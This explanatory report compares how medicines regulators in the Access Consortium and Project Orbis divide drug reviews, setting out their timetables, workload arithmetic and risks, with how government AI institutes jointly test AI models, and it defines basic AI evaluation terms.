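# Work-Sharing Between Medicines Regulators and Joint Testing of AI Models

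## The medicines regulators, the AI institutes and the work they share

In work-sharing, the medicines regulators of several countries divide the review of a new drug, read one another's reports and then decide separately whether to allow the drug onto their own markets. The regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom do this through the Access Consortium. All five also take part in Project Orbis, a programme in which partner agencies review cancer drugs at about the same time as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2024, a network of government institutes that test advanced AI models has run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models.

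The medicines regulators have shared work for longer than the AI institutes, on products they must eventually approve or refuse. They have had to settle who reads what, who may see which documents, and what happens when two agencies disagree, which are questions the AI institutes have only begun to face. The two fields have little else in common, however, and it isn't obvious that a routine for reading drug applications should carry over to AI models.

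### One drug, many reviews

A company needs permission to sell a medicine in each market, usually from the national regulator. The regulator's reviewers judge whether the manufacturer can make the drug to a consistent standard, whether the drug works, what harm it does, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm for a specific group of patients. They also decide what the label may claim and what it must warn about.

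Parts of a drug's assessment can reasonably differ from one country to the next. The World Health Organization (WHO) draft of *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020) mentions differences in the population that will take the drug, in the other medicines those patients use, and in climate, since a tablet may not keep as long in Singapore as in Bern. Most of the reading, though, is duplicated. Reviewers in Canberra, Ottawa, Singapore, Bern and London all read the same trial reports and animal studies, because each agency is responsible for its own decision.

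What they open is a dossier in a standard order, the common technical document. Companies used to compile a different one for each big market: Japan wanted a summary called the GAIYO, Europe wanted expert reports, and the FDA had its own format. In November 2000 the three regions agreed on one layout through the ICH, a body that sets common technical standards for medicines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the text as *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021). The dossier has five modules:

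- Module 1 holds the papers particular to one country or region, such as application forms and the proposed label.
- Module 2 holds overviews and summaries of everything that follows.
- Module 3 covers quality: what the drug consists of, how the company makes it and how it checks the result.
- Module 4 holds the non-clinical study reports, which cover pharmacology and toxicology in animals and cells.
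- Module 5 holds the clinical study reports, meaning the trials in people.

Modules 2 to 5 have the same format everywhere, so one agency can review Module 4 and another Module 5 without the company having to rewrite anything. But the guideline fixes only the order of the documents, so regulators can still ask for different studies. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025), co-written by staff at the drug company Eli Lilly, reports that some Access members want very extensive manufacturing data. Companies may then leave those countries out of a shared application or not submit one.

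The reviewers read the data, evaluate it in an assessment report, and send the company a list of questions. The report and the questions are most of what one agency can usefully share with another.

### Work-sharing, reliance and recognition

In work-sharing, the agencies divide the evaluation of a drug while it is still under way. In the usual Access pattern, as Skerritt and colleagues describe it, a single agency reviews each of Modules 3 to 5 and writes the assessment report. The other agencies peer-review that report, and together they draw up one consolidated list of questions for the company. Each agency then decides independently whether to approve the drug. The prostate-cancer drug apalutamide was an early case, one of eight products that Australia approved through Access between July 2018 and May 2020, according to *Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for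 New Prescription Medicines*.

Under reliance, a second agency gives real weight to the first one's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. It usually starts after the first agency has finished. Article 13 of the Swiss law on therapeutic products, for example, lets the regulator, Swissmedic, base all or part of its scientific review on the decision of a country with equivalent controls. In 2025 Swissmedic authorised 40 new active substances (drugs whose active ingredient is new to the country), nine of them under Article 13, according to Swissmedic's *Benchmarking 2025* (2026). The drawback of this route is delay, with the median Article 13 application reaching Swissmedic 460 days after the company had filed with the FDA.

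Recognition goes furthest, because the second agency accepts the first agency's decision as sufficient for its own and does not assess the science again. European Union states have had a mutual recognition procedure since 1995. Skerritt and colleagues point to a newer British route, "Recognition A", with a review time of 60 days. They find that among the other established regulators they looked at, only those of Mexico and New Zealand use recognition. The British route excludes many of the drugs a regulator might hesitate over, including first-in-class substances, cell therapies and products with only a conditional approval elsewhere.

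These categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. WHO's draft treats recognition as an especially formal kind of reliance and places work-sharing on the same scale, at the end where the relying agency does the most work itself. In practice, the important differences are when the second agency gets involved and whether it still makes its own decision. Work-sharing is the relevant comparison for AI testing, where several institutes also examine one product at the same time and none is bound by the others' conclusions.

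### Access and Project Orbis

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Health Canada, Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) and Swissmedic founded the Access Consortium in 2007 as ACSS, named after the initials of their countries. About a decade passed before they reviewed a drug together. *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium* dates the first work-sharing pilot to 2018, while *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries* records a first joint submission in 2017. The group took its present name after the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) joined in October 2020, because the old initials no longer matched its membership. The MHRA began sharing applications on 1 January 2021, according to the TGA.

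Nobody else has joined since, and the entry rules partly explain why. Under the Access Consortium's *Terms of Reference* (2023), a new agency must work within a similar legal framework, carry out its own full assessments against international standards, and write them in English. The existing members must agree unanimously, they admit only one newcomer at a time, and they allow no observers. This strictness makes sense because a member uses a colleague's report in place of its own first reading of the data. Skerritt and colleagues would like observers to be admitted, perhaps as a pilot, and name Brazil, New Zealand and South Korea among the countries that might be interested.

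The FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence started Project Orbis in May 2019. The first review, with Australia and Canada, led to the approval of a treatment for endometrial cancer. Orbis takes only cancer drugs, whereas Access takes drugs for any disease. Orbis also differs from Access in that the FDA leads the review, and how closely its partners follow depends on the type of application. Skerritt and colleagues therefore class Orbis as information-sharing and reserve the term work-sharing for Access. The FDA's *Project Orbis* page now lists eight partner agencies: the five Access members and the regulators of Brazil, Israel and Japan.

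The Access Consortium says regulators share work because they receive more applications, the applications are more complicated, and the resources for handling them are under growing pressure. A medium-sized agency has to assess much the same science as the FDA with fewer people.

A second reason is that companies tend to file first in the largest markets and in the others later, often much later. Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026) reports that, for drugs each authority approved in 2025, the median delay between the first filing anywhere and the filing with that authority was 569 days in Switzerland, 670 in Canada and 700 in Australia, compared with 69 for the EMA. Faster reviews at Health Canada would not shorten the 670-day delay, because the agency had no application to review during that time.

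A shared application route makes the five Access Consortium countries a more attractive place to file. Together they have about 150 million inhabitants, and in the consortium's *Strategic Plan 2021-2024* the members wrote that they aspired to be "regulators of choice". Swissmedic's figures are consistent with this. In 2025 the median delay between filing with the FDA and filing with Swissmedic was 405 days for all new active substances, but 79 days for those that came through Access. The 79-day median is based on eight applications, and companies choose which drugs to submit through Access, so some of the difference may come from companies that planned to file early anyway.

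### The AI institutes and their Network

In this report, an AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Examples include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, France's INESIA, and the AI Safety Institutes of Canada and Singapore. The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the network's members as "technical organisations". They mainly measure AI models, whereas medicines regulators approve or refuse medicines.

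Ten members launched that Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after a statement of intent at a summit in Seoul. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Along with the launch, NIST, the US standards agency, announced findings from a first multilateral joint testing exercise. The regulators in Access, by contrast, had known each other for about ten years before they tried a joint review.

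In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time, and in 2026 it led the work of turning what members had learned into written guidance. The first such document was ready for a meeting in Seoul in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The ten members had not changed.

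Four countries belong to both Access and the Network: Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Switzerland belongs only to Access.

| Country or bloc | Access | Project Orbis | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Singapore, United Kingdom | member | partner | member |
| Switzerland | member | partner | no |
| United States | no | leader | member |
| Japan | no | partner | member |
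| Brazil, Israel | no | partner | no |
| European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea | no | no | member |

The overlap shouldn't be given too much weight, because only the governments overlap. The MHRA and the AI Security Institute are separate bodies with different staff and powers, and experience in one does not automatically pass to the other.

### Some terms from AI testing

Most tests of AI models start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The tester sends the model a prompt, the text it has to respond to, including any instructions on how to respond. The model generates its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word.

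At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software draws one token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The temperature setting controls how much the scores affect the odds. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing it is exp(*z_i*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*/*T*) over all tokens *j*. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a 73% chance of being drawn. At 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. Near zero, the software almost always draws the highest-scoring token. Two institutes that ask the same model the same question at different temperatures can therefore get different answers, and even at one temperature a single run may not be typical.

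The token limit is the largest number of tokens the model may produce. A model that works through a problem in writing before it answers may need many tokens, and a tight limit can turn a correct solution into a failure by cutting the text off before the end.

An agent is a model with tools. Software around the model (the scaffolding) lets it run programs, search the web or send messages, returns the results to it, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Agents are harder to test than models that only answer questions, because the tester also has to build the tools and a closed environment for them. The Network's July 2026 guidance (NAAIMES 2026, cited under the Network's new initials) largely left agent tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards and the interpretation of results to other publications.

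Testers also have to grade the answers, which takes only a few lines of code for multiple-choice questions. For free text or the record of an agent's actions, they often use a judge model, a second language model that grades the first according to written instructions. A judge model is cheaper than a human grader and doesn't tire, but it makes mistakes, and two judge models may grade the same answer differently.

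All these settings affect whether two laboratories have tested the same thing. Under the WHO draft, a medicines regulator would confirm the "sameness" of a product (its ingredients, strength and manufacturing process) before relying on a foreign assessment. An AI tester would have to confirm the model version, prompt, temperature, token limit, tools and judge. These settings do not yet have a standard layout like the ICH's. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, when it asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agreed that the right settings depend on whether the tester wants to know the best a model can do or how it will behave in ordinary use.

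Finally, a model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, and any institute with enough computing power can then run an identical copy on its own machines for as long as it likes. If the developer keeps the weights private, they are closed. Outside testers normally reach such a model through the developer's service, on the developer's terms, and have to rely on its assurance that the model hasn't changed since their colleagues abroad tested it.

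## How the Access Consortium divides one drug application

A company can ask for work-sharing if it plans to file a drug with at least two of the five Access regulators at the same time. The Access Consortium (2021) describes the steps in its operational procedures for new active substances, last revised on 1 June 2025. The procedures also apply to new indications (new medical uses for a drug already on sale). For a new indication, one agency generally reviews the clinical trials in Module 5 and the others read its report. A new active substance comes with a full dossier, so the agencies have more to divide.

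### Before the company files

At least three months before filing, the company sends an expression of interest to every agency it wants to involve. It states on the form whether it will use standard or priority review, which must be the same in every country, and whether it wants 30 or 60 days to answer the agencies' questions. The agencies then discuss whether the application is suitable.

The Access Consortium expects the company to give every agency the same data in Modules 2 to 5. The company lists any differences in a table on the form, and the agencies decide whether joint review can still work. For example, if the Australian report described a trial that was missing from the Canadian file, Health Canada could hardly base a decision on that report.

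Sharing the work doesn't reduce the fees. The company still has to file a complete electronic package in each country, with local documents and a local label, and pay each agency in full, according to *Around the Globe* in DIA Global Forum, the magazine of an association of drug-development professionals. The Australian regulator, the TGA, says in its *Access Consortium* questions and answers that joint reviews take considerable coordination and that agencies have to recover the cost.

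The agencies negotiate who reviews what based on available staff, deadlines and the particular drug, and the TGA says the result differs with each application. There are models for two to five agencies, though the larger groups took a while to appear. Swissmedic announced the first completed four-way review in March 2021, and DIA Global Forum reported that late that year all five agencies were working together on two applications. The data come in only three modules, so five agencies can also divide the work by section within a module.

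Some subjects belong to more than one module. If an impurity in the manufacturing data raises a question about toxicity, the agencies send that question to whoever is reviewing Module 4. Different kinds of teams handle bioavailability (how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream and how fast) in different agencies, so the agencies decide case by case who reviews it.

The company can also meet the regulators before it files. It usually discusses the science with the agency that leads on Module 5. It may ask for a joint meeting with several agencies, but they can decline if they lack the resources. A separate call about logistics takes place about a month before filing, and the company writes up what everyone agreed. By then the agencies should have confirmed that they will take part and sent the company an evaluation plan with dates.

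This work-sharing requires the agencies to show each other a company's confidential data. They do so under bilateral confidentiality agreements and memoranda of understanding, and exchange the documents on a secure platform open only to authorised staff. The TGA says that information goes to all the Access partners, even those to which the company has not applied.

### The first 120 days

Each agency screens the application separately to check that the forms, fees and data meet its own legal requirements. Screening takes 30 to 45 days, after which the agency tells the company's local office whether it accepts the file. The day of acceptance is day 0. The agencies aim to start on the same date, although their screening times vary.

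Suppose a company files a new drug in Switzerland, Canada and Australia. Swissmedic might review Module 3 (quality), Health Canada Module 4 (non-clinical studies) and the TGA Module 5 (clinical studies). The procedures give this three-way split as an example but don't name the agencies.

For the first 90 days, each agency assesses its assigned module using its own national guidelines and writes an assessment report and a list of questions. Each of the three also reviews its own Module 1, because the proposed label is specific to each country.

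On day 90 they exchange reports and begin 25 days of peer review. The TGA reads the Swiss report on quality and the Canadian report on the animal studies, while the other two read the Australian report on the trials. Peer reviewers can open the underlying modules, add questions and arrange calls with the reviewers who wrote the report. A Canadian clinician might ask why the Australian report accepts a trial in which many patients dropped out. If Canadian guidelines require something that the Australian ones don't, Health Canada does a supplementary evaluation of that point during the same 25 days.

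In the last five days the agencies finalise their reports and merge their questions on Modules 2 to 5 into a single list. Most questions are common to all the agencies, and those that only one country needs answered carry a prefix: A for Australia, C for Canada, S for Singapore, CH for Switzerland and UK for the United Kingdom. On day 120 each agency sends the list to the company's local office. Because the questions have been merged, the company receives one question about the dropouts instead of three slightly different ones.

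The TGA and the MHRA also give the company their own assessment reports, but no agency gives it another agency's report. In this example, the company would see the Australian report on the trials at day 120, but not the Swiss or Canadian ones.

### The answers and the second round

The company now has 30 or 60 days to answer, whichever it chose on its form. It sends every agency its answers to the common questions. It sends answers to country-specific questions on the data only to the agency that asked, unless others want a copy, so the files in the different countries begin to differ. Towards the end of the evaluation, the company can file a "catch-up" package that brings them all up to date.

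Each agency assesses the answers for its own module in 25 days, and the other agencies have 15 days to peer-review the assessment. After another five days, the agencies finalise the reports again. If nothing is outstanding, they move on to their national procedures. Otherwise, they send a second list of questions. The company answers in 15 days, and the agencies assess the answers in another 15. If only one country still has questions, the others can go ahead without it.

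| Step | Days allowed | Calendar day at the end | Day at the end, without stopped clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies assess their modules | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Peer review | 25 | 115 | 115 |
| Final reports and joint list of questions | 5 | 120 | 120 |
| Company answers | 30 or 60 | 150 or 180 | 120 |
| Agencies assess the answers | 25 | 175 or 205 | 145 |
| Peer review | 15 | 190 or 220 | 160 |
| Final reports, second list if necessary | 5 | 195 or 225 | 165 |
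| Company answers the second list | 15 | 210 or 240 | 165 |
| Agencies assess those answers | 15 | 225 or 255 | 180 |

Formal work-sharing ends by day 225 or day 255, depending on how long the company wanted for its first answers. The last column leaves out time spent waiting for the company, which every agency except Health Canada excludes from its own deadlines. All these times are targets, and the agencies can agree on different ones with the company.

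The agencies then finish the labels, consult expert committees where needed, and decide separately. Most aim to decide by day 300.

### How much work the division saves

The timetable is no shorter for five agencies than for two, but the agencies save staff time. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much.

Let a full review of the shared modules cost one unit of work. If *n* agencies work alone, they spend *n* units between them. If they share, they do one full review together, and each part of it also has *n* − 1 peer reviewers. Let peer review cost a share *p* of a full review. The total is then 1 + (*n* − 1)*p*, and the average saving per agency is

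1 − [1 + (*n* − 1)*p*] / *n*.

The timetable allows 90 days for the first assessment and 25 for peer review, so a first guess for *p* is 25/90, or about 0.28. With that value, three agencies sharing an application do 1.56 units of work instead of three, a saving of about 48%. Two agencies save 36%, four save 54% and five save 58%. Each extra agency adds less to the saving, which can't exceed 1 − *p*, or 72%, because each agency still has to read the others' reports.

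Elapsed days only roughly measure effort. A reviewer who has 25 days to read a report may spend three of them on it, or most of them if something looks wrong. The second round also has more peer review relative to assessment than the first. Over both rounds, peer review gets 40 days (25 + 15) and assessment gets 115 (90 + 25), which makes *p* 0.35 and lowers the savings to 43% for three agencies and 52% for five. These figures leave out Module 1, which every agency reviews for itself, and the time spent on coordination.

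Savings also vary around the average, depending on which part an agency reviews. Suppose the clinical module (Module 5) makes up half the work, quality 30% and the non-clinical studies 20%. With *p* at 0.28, the agency reviewing the clinical module saves 36%, the one reviewing quality 51% and the one reviewing the non-clinical studies 58%. An agency that always reviewed the clinical module would save the least, so it makes sense for agencies to take turns over several applications, as far as each has the right specialists.

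The effort saved depends on *p*. If peer reviewers check so much of the data that *p* approaches 1, the agencies are back to doing full reviews in parallel and save nothing. Institutes that divided up tests of an AI model would likewise save effort only if reading a colleague's results took much less work than running the test again.

### What the agencies leave out

The procedures exclude two kinds of application. One is for conditional or provisional approval, which lets a drug onto the market on early evidence while the company completes its trials. The other is for a later change to a drug that has already been through work-sharing, such as a new formulation, though new indications are exempt from this exclusion. Companies must also file the complete dossier at the start rather than in instalments.

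In an emergency, the agencies set aside two of their own rules for one drug, the COVID-19 treatment molnupiravir, approved in 2022. The TGA's *Access Consortium New Active Substance (NAS) Work Sharing Initiative* page lists 40 approvals up to 9 January 2025 and marks two, including molnupiravir, as provisional. The TGA had admitted the drug to the provisional route in August 2021, six weeks after the consortium published the exclusion. It also accepted the data in instalments, as it did for other COVID-19 treatments and vaccines, and says that it used work-sharing to speed up the review.

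The other provisional entry is a 2021 approval for a new use of the cancer drug cemiplimab. No reason is listed for it. The company may well have applied before the June 2021 procedures existed, since a review usually takes most of a year.

Corinne Wenger, who heads regulatory affairs at Roche's Swiss affiliate, would like the consortium to drop both exclusions. Her one suggestion for improving Access, in a panel discussion recorded in Swissmedic's *How to reach more patients faster* (2025), was to admit conditional approvals, new formulations and other changes, and to make its timelines shorter than the national ones. In her presentation there, she also said that the consortium was expected to extend work-sharing to conditional approvals and to changes over a drug's lifetime. Conditional approvals would be harder to add because the agencies would have to agree on how much early evidence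 is enough and then track what the company still has to provide to each of them.

### Faster reviews: the Promise pilot

Priority review is a faster route for drugs that patients need urgently. Under the procedures in Health Canada's *Access Consortium* (2021), a company seeking priority review first had to get priority status in each country. Only Australia, Canada and Switzerland had formal priority routes, although Singapore and the UK might agree to speed up their reviews in suitable cases. If one country refused that status, the application no longer followed the same pathway in every country.

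The consortium launched the Promise pilot in December 2023 to let the agencies consider one request together. The drug must be for a serious, life-threatening or severely debilitating condition, and no other treatment can be registered and marketed for that use in the participating countries. The second condition seems to rule out a drug that has an existing alternative, even if it is much better. Swissmedic's *New Access Work-Sharing Pathway for Priority Procedures* (2023) presents these criteria as the common ground between the agencies' national rules and says the consortium will review the scope after the pilot.

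The company starts earlier than usual, submitting an expression of interest six months before filing. The agencies check eligibility and choose a lead. Three or four months before filing, the company sends all of them the same evidence that the drug offers a significant therapeutic benefit. The lead agency assesses it and the others peer-review the assessment. If they have questions, the company has two days to reply. The agencies try to reach a consensus at least two months before filing.

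The agencies don't have to agree on whether to grant a request for priority review. Each may still apply its national criteria, and if some accept the request and others refuse, the company can use Promise with those that accepted or take the standard Access route with all of them. A company refused priority status under Promise can still ask for it nationally, but it has no right of appeal within Promise. Even so, this is the closest the Access agencies come to making a joint decision, and it concerns only how fast they will review the drug.

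Screening takes 25 days after the company files, and the agencies aim to make their national decisions by day 180, compared with day 300 on the standard route. They normally send questions as they arise and give the company 15 days for each reply, but they may instead send a joint list and allow up to 30 days. Because the process starts earlier, a company whose trial is still running may not yet know whether the results will justify priority. The Access Consortium encourages such companies to express interest anyway and withdraw from the pilot if the results are disappointing.

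### Generic medicines

A generic medicine contains the same active ingredient as an existing drug, so its dossier is much shorter. Regulators mainly check whether the company makes it properly and whether it is bioequivalent to the original, meaning the body absorbs the same amount of the ingredient at about the same rate.

Under the Access Consortium's *Operational procedures for the Generic Medicines Work-Sharing Initiative* (2016; current version August 2024), one agency, the reference agency, usually reviews all of Modules 2 to 5 of the dossier. The other agencies peer-review its report and handle their own Module 1. The consortium took this arrangement from the European Union's decentralised procedure. The company may suggest a reference agency, but the regulators choose it.

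The first assessment takes 60 days instead of 90, followed by the same 25 days of peer review and five days to finalise. The company again has 30 or 60 days to answer. In the second round, the reference agency takes 30 days to assess the answers, the other agencies take 15 days for peer review, and all the agencies take five days to finish. The whole process takes 170 to 200 days. A second list of questions adds 35 days.

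The total saving follows the same formula because there is still one full review and *n* − 1 peer reviews. When *p* is 25/60, three agencies together save 39%. Each peer reviewer saves 58%, but the reference agency saves nothing on that application, so an agency benefits only if it is sometimes a peer reviewer.

In practice, *p* may be lower. DIA Global Forum's *Sharing the Regulatory Workload* reports that when the consortium reviewed its first shared generic, Health Canada and Swissmedic worked from the Australian reports without reviewing the application documents in depth themselves. This gave them more time for the key quality and clinical questions.

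Choosing the original product for comparison is a particular difficulty with generics. A brand-name tablet sold in Canada may differ slightly from the one sold in Australia, and a company that ran separate studies against each would have what the Access Consortium counts as a major difference between its dossiers. All five agencies can accept a study against a foreign product, though their conditions vary. For products from Europe, Australia requires that the foreign and local versions look identical, come from the same global company and dissolve similarly, and its rule covers only medicines taken by mouth. Canada requires the same ingredients in the same amounts and, in general, a highly soluble drug. For a licence covering the whole United Kingdom, the MHRA can accept comparison products from Europe but not from the United States, Canada or Australia, because EU requirements still apply.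 A single study against a European product may therefore serve all five countries, if the drug meets every agency's conditions.

Biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, go through essentially the same steps as new active substances. They have no priority route.

### Where the division can go wrong

The most serious risk is that the first agency makes a mistake and the other agencies don't notice. Peer reviewers start from the first agency's report, and the procedures let them decide when to look at the data behind it. They are fairly well placed to catch a weak argument, because the argument is in the report. A cluster of liver injuries that the first reviewer overlooked in an appendix would be much harder to catch, because the report wouldn't mention it. The work on the first shared generic shows that an agency may read the original documents only lightly when it trusts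 the agency that wrote the report.

Work-sharing can lower each country's chance of missing a flaw while raising the chance that all the countries miss it together. Suppose that a full review misses a certain flaw 10% of the time, that a peer reviewer who reads only the report misses it 60% of the time, and that the agencies' mistakes are independent. If three agencies do full reviews without talking to each other, each country has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, and the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they share the work, the flaw gets through only when the first agency and both peer reviewers miss it, which happens 3.6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6). It then gets through in all three countries at once, with no independent review elsewhere to catch it.

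The numbers are invented, and real mistakes are not independent, since even separate reviewers read the same company's summaries. The result also depends on how much a peer reviewer can see. If the flaw is missing from the report and each peer reviewer overlooks it nine times in ten, the shared review misses it 8.1% of the time, so peer review adds very little. Having peer reviewers check a sample of the raw data would help, but it would also raise *p* and reduce the saving.

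Rolling questions, which an agency sends during its assessment instead of saving them for the joint list, cause different problems. They are normal in priority reviews, but an agency may also choose them for its own module on the standard route. In the target timetable, they go out on days 60, 90, 120 and 150, and the answers come back 15 days later. The answers due on day 105 arrive during peer review, when colleagues are already reading a report written without them. Those due on day 135 arrive while the company is also preparing its reply to the joint list. The agencies leave rolling questions out of that list, so the company no longer has all the questions in one place.

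Roche's experience suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Wenger reported faster approvals than under the local standard processes, but the difficulties she named included short response times, requests outside the agreed cycle, and uncertainty about which questions were major and which were minor. German labelling requirements made the Swiss deadlines particularly tight. She also mentioned the work of keeping Modules 2 to 5 the same in every country. Each extra request from a single agency makes that harder, because the answer changes one country's file before the others.

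National guidelines still differ, and the procedures limit this problem without removing it. Each agency reviews its modules under its own country's guidelines. If another country has additional requirements, its regulator may need to do what the TGA calls "a further abridged evaluation". A few of these are manageable, but if every agency needs one for every module, peer review becomes ordinary review again and most of the saving disappears. The company can avoid some of this by meeting the strictest requirement on each point from the start, which may mean producing manufacturing data that only one regulator requires.

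Other differences remain however well the agencies work together. Swissmedic says some items need a Swiss review, such as the wording of the label, proof of good manufacturing practice, and the plan for managing the drug's risks after approval. The agencies may discuss labels together, but they expect the final texts to differ.

### Plans to 2028

The consortium's current plans are mostly about how to run joint reviews. In March 2025, Swissmedic's *Launch Strategic Plan Access Consortium 2025* (2025) announced the plan for 2025 to 2028. Its four objectives are stronger work-sharing, a broader approach to the lifecycle of medicines, support for regulatory innovation and better engagement with stakeholders. The members also said they were introducing a cloud-based workspace for joint reviews. On Health Canada's *Access Consortium* page, they encourage companies to apply to all five countries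 because such applications "bring the most benefits". That fits the arithmetic above, although applying to three agencies already achieves most of the saving.

The heads of the five agencies agreed an action plan for 2026 on 30 March, at the first meeting chaired by the MHRA, which had taken over from Swissmedic. The MHRA's *Access Consortium sets 2026 priorities to accelerate work-sharing and improve patient access* (2026) reports that they want to improve the work-sharing process and respond faster to expressions of interest and applications, but it gives no target in days. It describes a shared, secure digital platform as still under development. If this is the workspace from the strategic plan, it was unfinished a year after the members first announced it. Roche's presentation in 2025 mentioned plans for a single portal for submissions to the regulators, which could save companies some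 of the work of keeping five files consistent.

The action plan also covers work other than new drug applications. The agencies have begun work on relying on one another's assessments of clinical trials, and they endorsed a network for the scientists who test batches of medicines. Both come under the consortium's GROWTH manifesto, a set of commitments on governance, reliance, openness, work-sharing and transformation. HSA's *Access Consortium*, from Singapore's regulator, describes a new working group on clinical trials, which is to harmonise requirements and look for work the agencies could share before a company has a finished dossier to submit.

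## How Project Orbis lets partners join an FDA review

In Project Orbis, partner agencies review an application alongside the FDA and can see the FDA's work. The agencies don't divide the application's modules among themselves. Richard Pazdur, the oncologist who started the programme, stressed that the FDA does its entire review as usual and doesn't outsource any of it to partners (Pazdur, 2025, in *Reflections on 25 Years of Global Oncology*).

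Orbis grew out of confidential calls about cancer drugs under review. The FDA began these with the EMA in 2004 and later added Canada, Japan, Australia and Switzerland. Its staff noticed that the other agencies often had no application for a drug that the FDA was reviewing or had already approved. The delay was a problem for the FDA too, because cancer trials usually run in several countries and should compare a new drug with the best current treatment. That comparison is difficult if the treatment is sold only in the United States. The FDA therefore has a reason to lead Orbis even though leading doesn't reduce its work.

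### Choosing the drug and the partners

An FDA review team can nominate an application, or the company can ask to take part. According to the FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*, the team considers how impressive the results are, whether patients lack good alternatives, and whether the drug has breakthrough designation, an FDA status for drugs with unusually promising early evidence. The FDA also generally expects the application to qualify for its priority review. Partners can propose drugs too, but the FDA coordinates the selection, and the MHRA forwards companies' first enquiries to the FDA.

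The company sends the FDA a global submission plan for the countries where it hopes to file. The FDA's oncology centre then asks the partners whether they want to join, and the partners use the plan to judge whether they will have reviewers free. In Britain, the MHRA accepts provisionally, the FDA informs the American parent company, and the parent gives the MHRA the details of its British affiliate. The MHRA takes part only if the affiliate agrees. The FDA encourages companies to file with every interested partner, but the companies decide. The programme's coordinator, de Claro, said in a talk, *International Regulatory Collaboration* (2023), that the median application involved three countries.

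The company also signs a letter for each participating agency, authorising the FDA to share the company's data with that agency. Each letter covers one application, so the company has to sign new letters if it later applies for a new use of the same drug.

The regulators also need legal commitments to each other. In its *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment*, signed on 23 July 2026, the FDA promises Japan's regulators that it will show their confidential material only to staff who need it, destroy it after use and report any suspected breach within a day. The FDA may send Japan certain trade secrets in return, at its own discretion.

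### Types A, B and C

Each partner's part in the review depends mainly on when the company files in that country. The MHRA's guidance sets out three types.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company files with the partner | within a month of filing with the FDA | more than a month after | any time after |
| Partner sees the FDA's reviews | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-country review meetings | yes | yes | no |
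| Partner attends FDA review meetings | yes | yes | unlikely |
| Review at the same time as the FDA | expected | possible | unlikely |
| Decision at about the same time | possible | no | no |

Suppose a company files with the FDA on 1 March and the FDA decides on 1 September. If the company files in Canada on 20 March, in Brazil on 1 June and in Israel on 1 October, Canada would normally join as Type A, Brazil as Type B and Israel as Type C.

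An application filed early can still be Type B, because the MHRA also classes it that way if its own decision will come more than three months after the FDA's. Health Canada's target for a priority review is 180 days, which in this example ends on 16 September. Its target for a standard review is 300 days, which ends in mid-January. By the MHRA's definition, the later date would make the Canadian review Type B even though the company had filed within three weeks.

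The MHRA also calls Type C "Written Report Only". It is intended for drugs on which the FDA has already acted, although some partners may accept the file sooner. The partner works from the FDA's completed review documents, which makes Type C close to ordinary reliance. Pazdur said many agencies lack the staff to keep up with the FDA and choose to wait for its approval and use its reviews.

### Meetings, questions and the Assessment Aid

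During the review, the agencies discuss the application on regular conference calls. The FDA also invites partners to its meetings with the company and to its internal review meetings, where they can hear FDA reviewers argue before settling on a view. An Access peer reviewer, by contrast, normally receives a colleague's report on day 90, after the first assessment is complete.

In Orbis, each agency can send the company questions whenever they arise, whereas Access agencies send a single list on day 120. To reduce duplication, an Orbis agency shows its questions to the others for comment before sending them, or shortly afterwards if the matter is urgent. Each question goes to the company's office in the agency's region, and the company sends its answer to every agency that has the application. A company may therefore face questions from several agencies at once, but an agency can pursue a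 problem on the day it finds it.

The FDA can approve the drug without waiting for the company to finish answering questions from partner agencies, and each agency keeps its own deadlines.

The main shared document is the Assessment Aid, a review template with separate parts for the data, the company's position and the FDA's assessment. The company gives its account of the evidence, and the FDA writes its evaluation beside it instead of copying the same tables into a separate report. This is the FDA's formal review document, and de Claro described it as the partners' "core reference document". The company doesn't have to use the template. The FDA's oncology centre reports using it for 48 of the 70 approvals it counted in 2025.

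The Assessment Aid's layout makes disagreements between the company and the FDA easy to find. It may be less helpful for finding problems that both missed, because a partner who starts from it is starting from the company's selection of what matters.

### The first review: endometrial cancer in 2019

The first Orbis application was for lenvatinib and pembrolizumab, used together to treat advanced cancer of the lining of the womb. Both drugs were already on sale in the United States, Canada and Australia for other uses. The new use was for women who had few other options. Their cancer had progressed after earlier drug treatment, they could not have curative surgery or radiotherapy, and their tumours lacked two related markers of faulty DNA repair.

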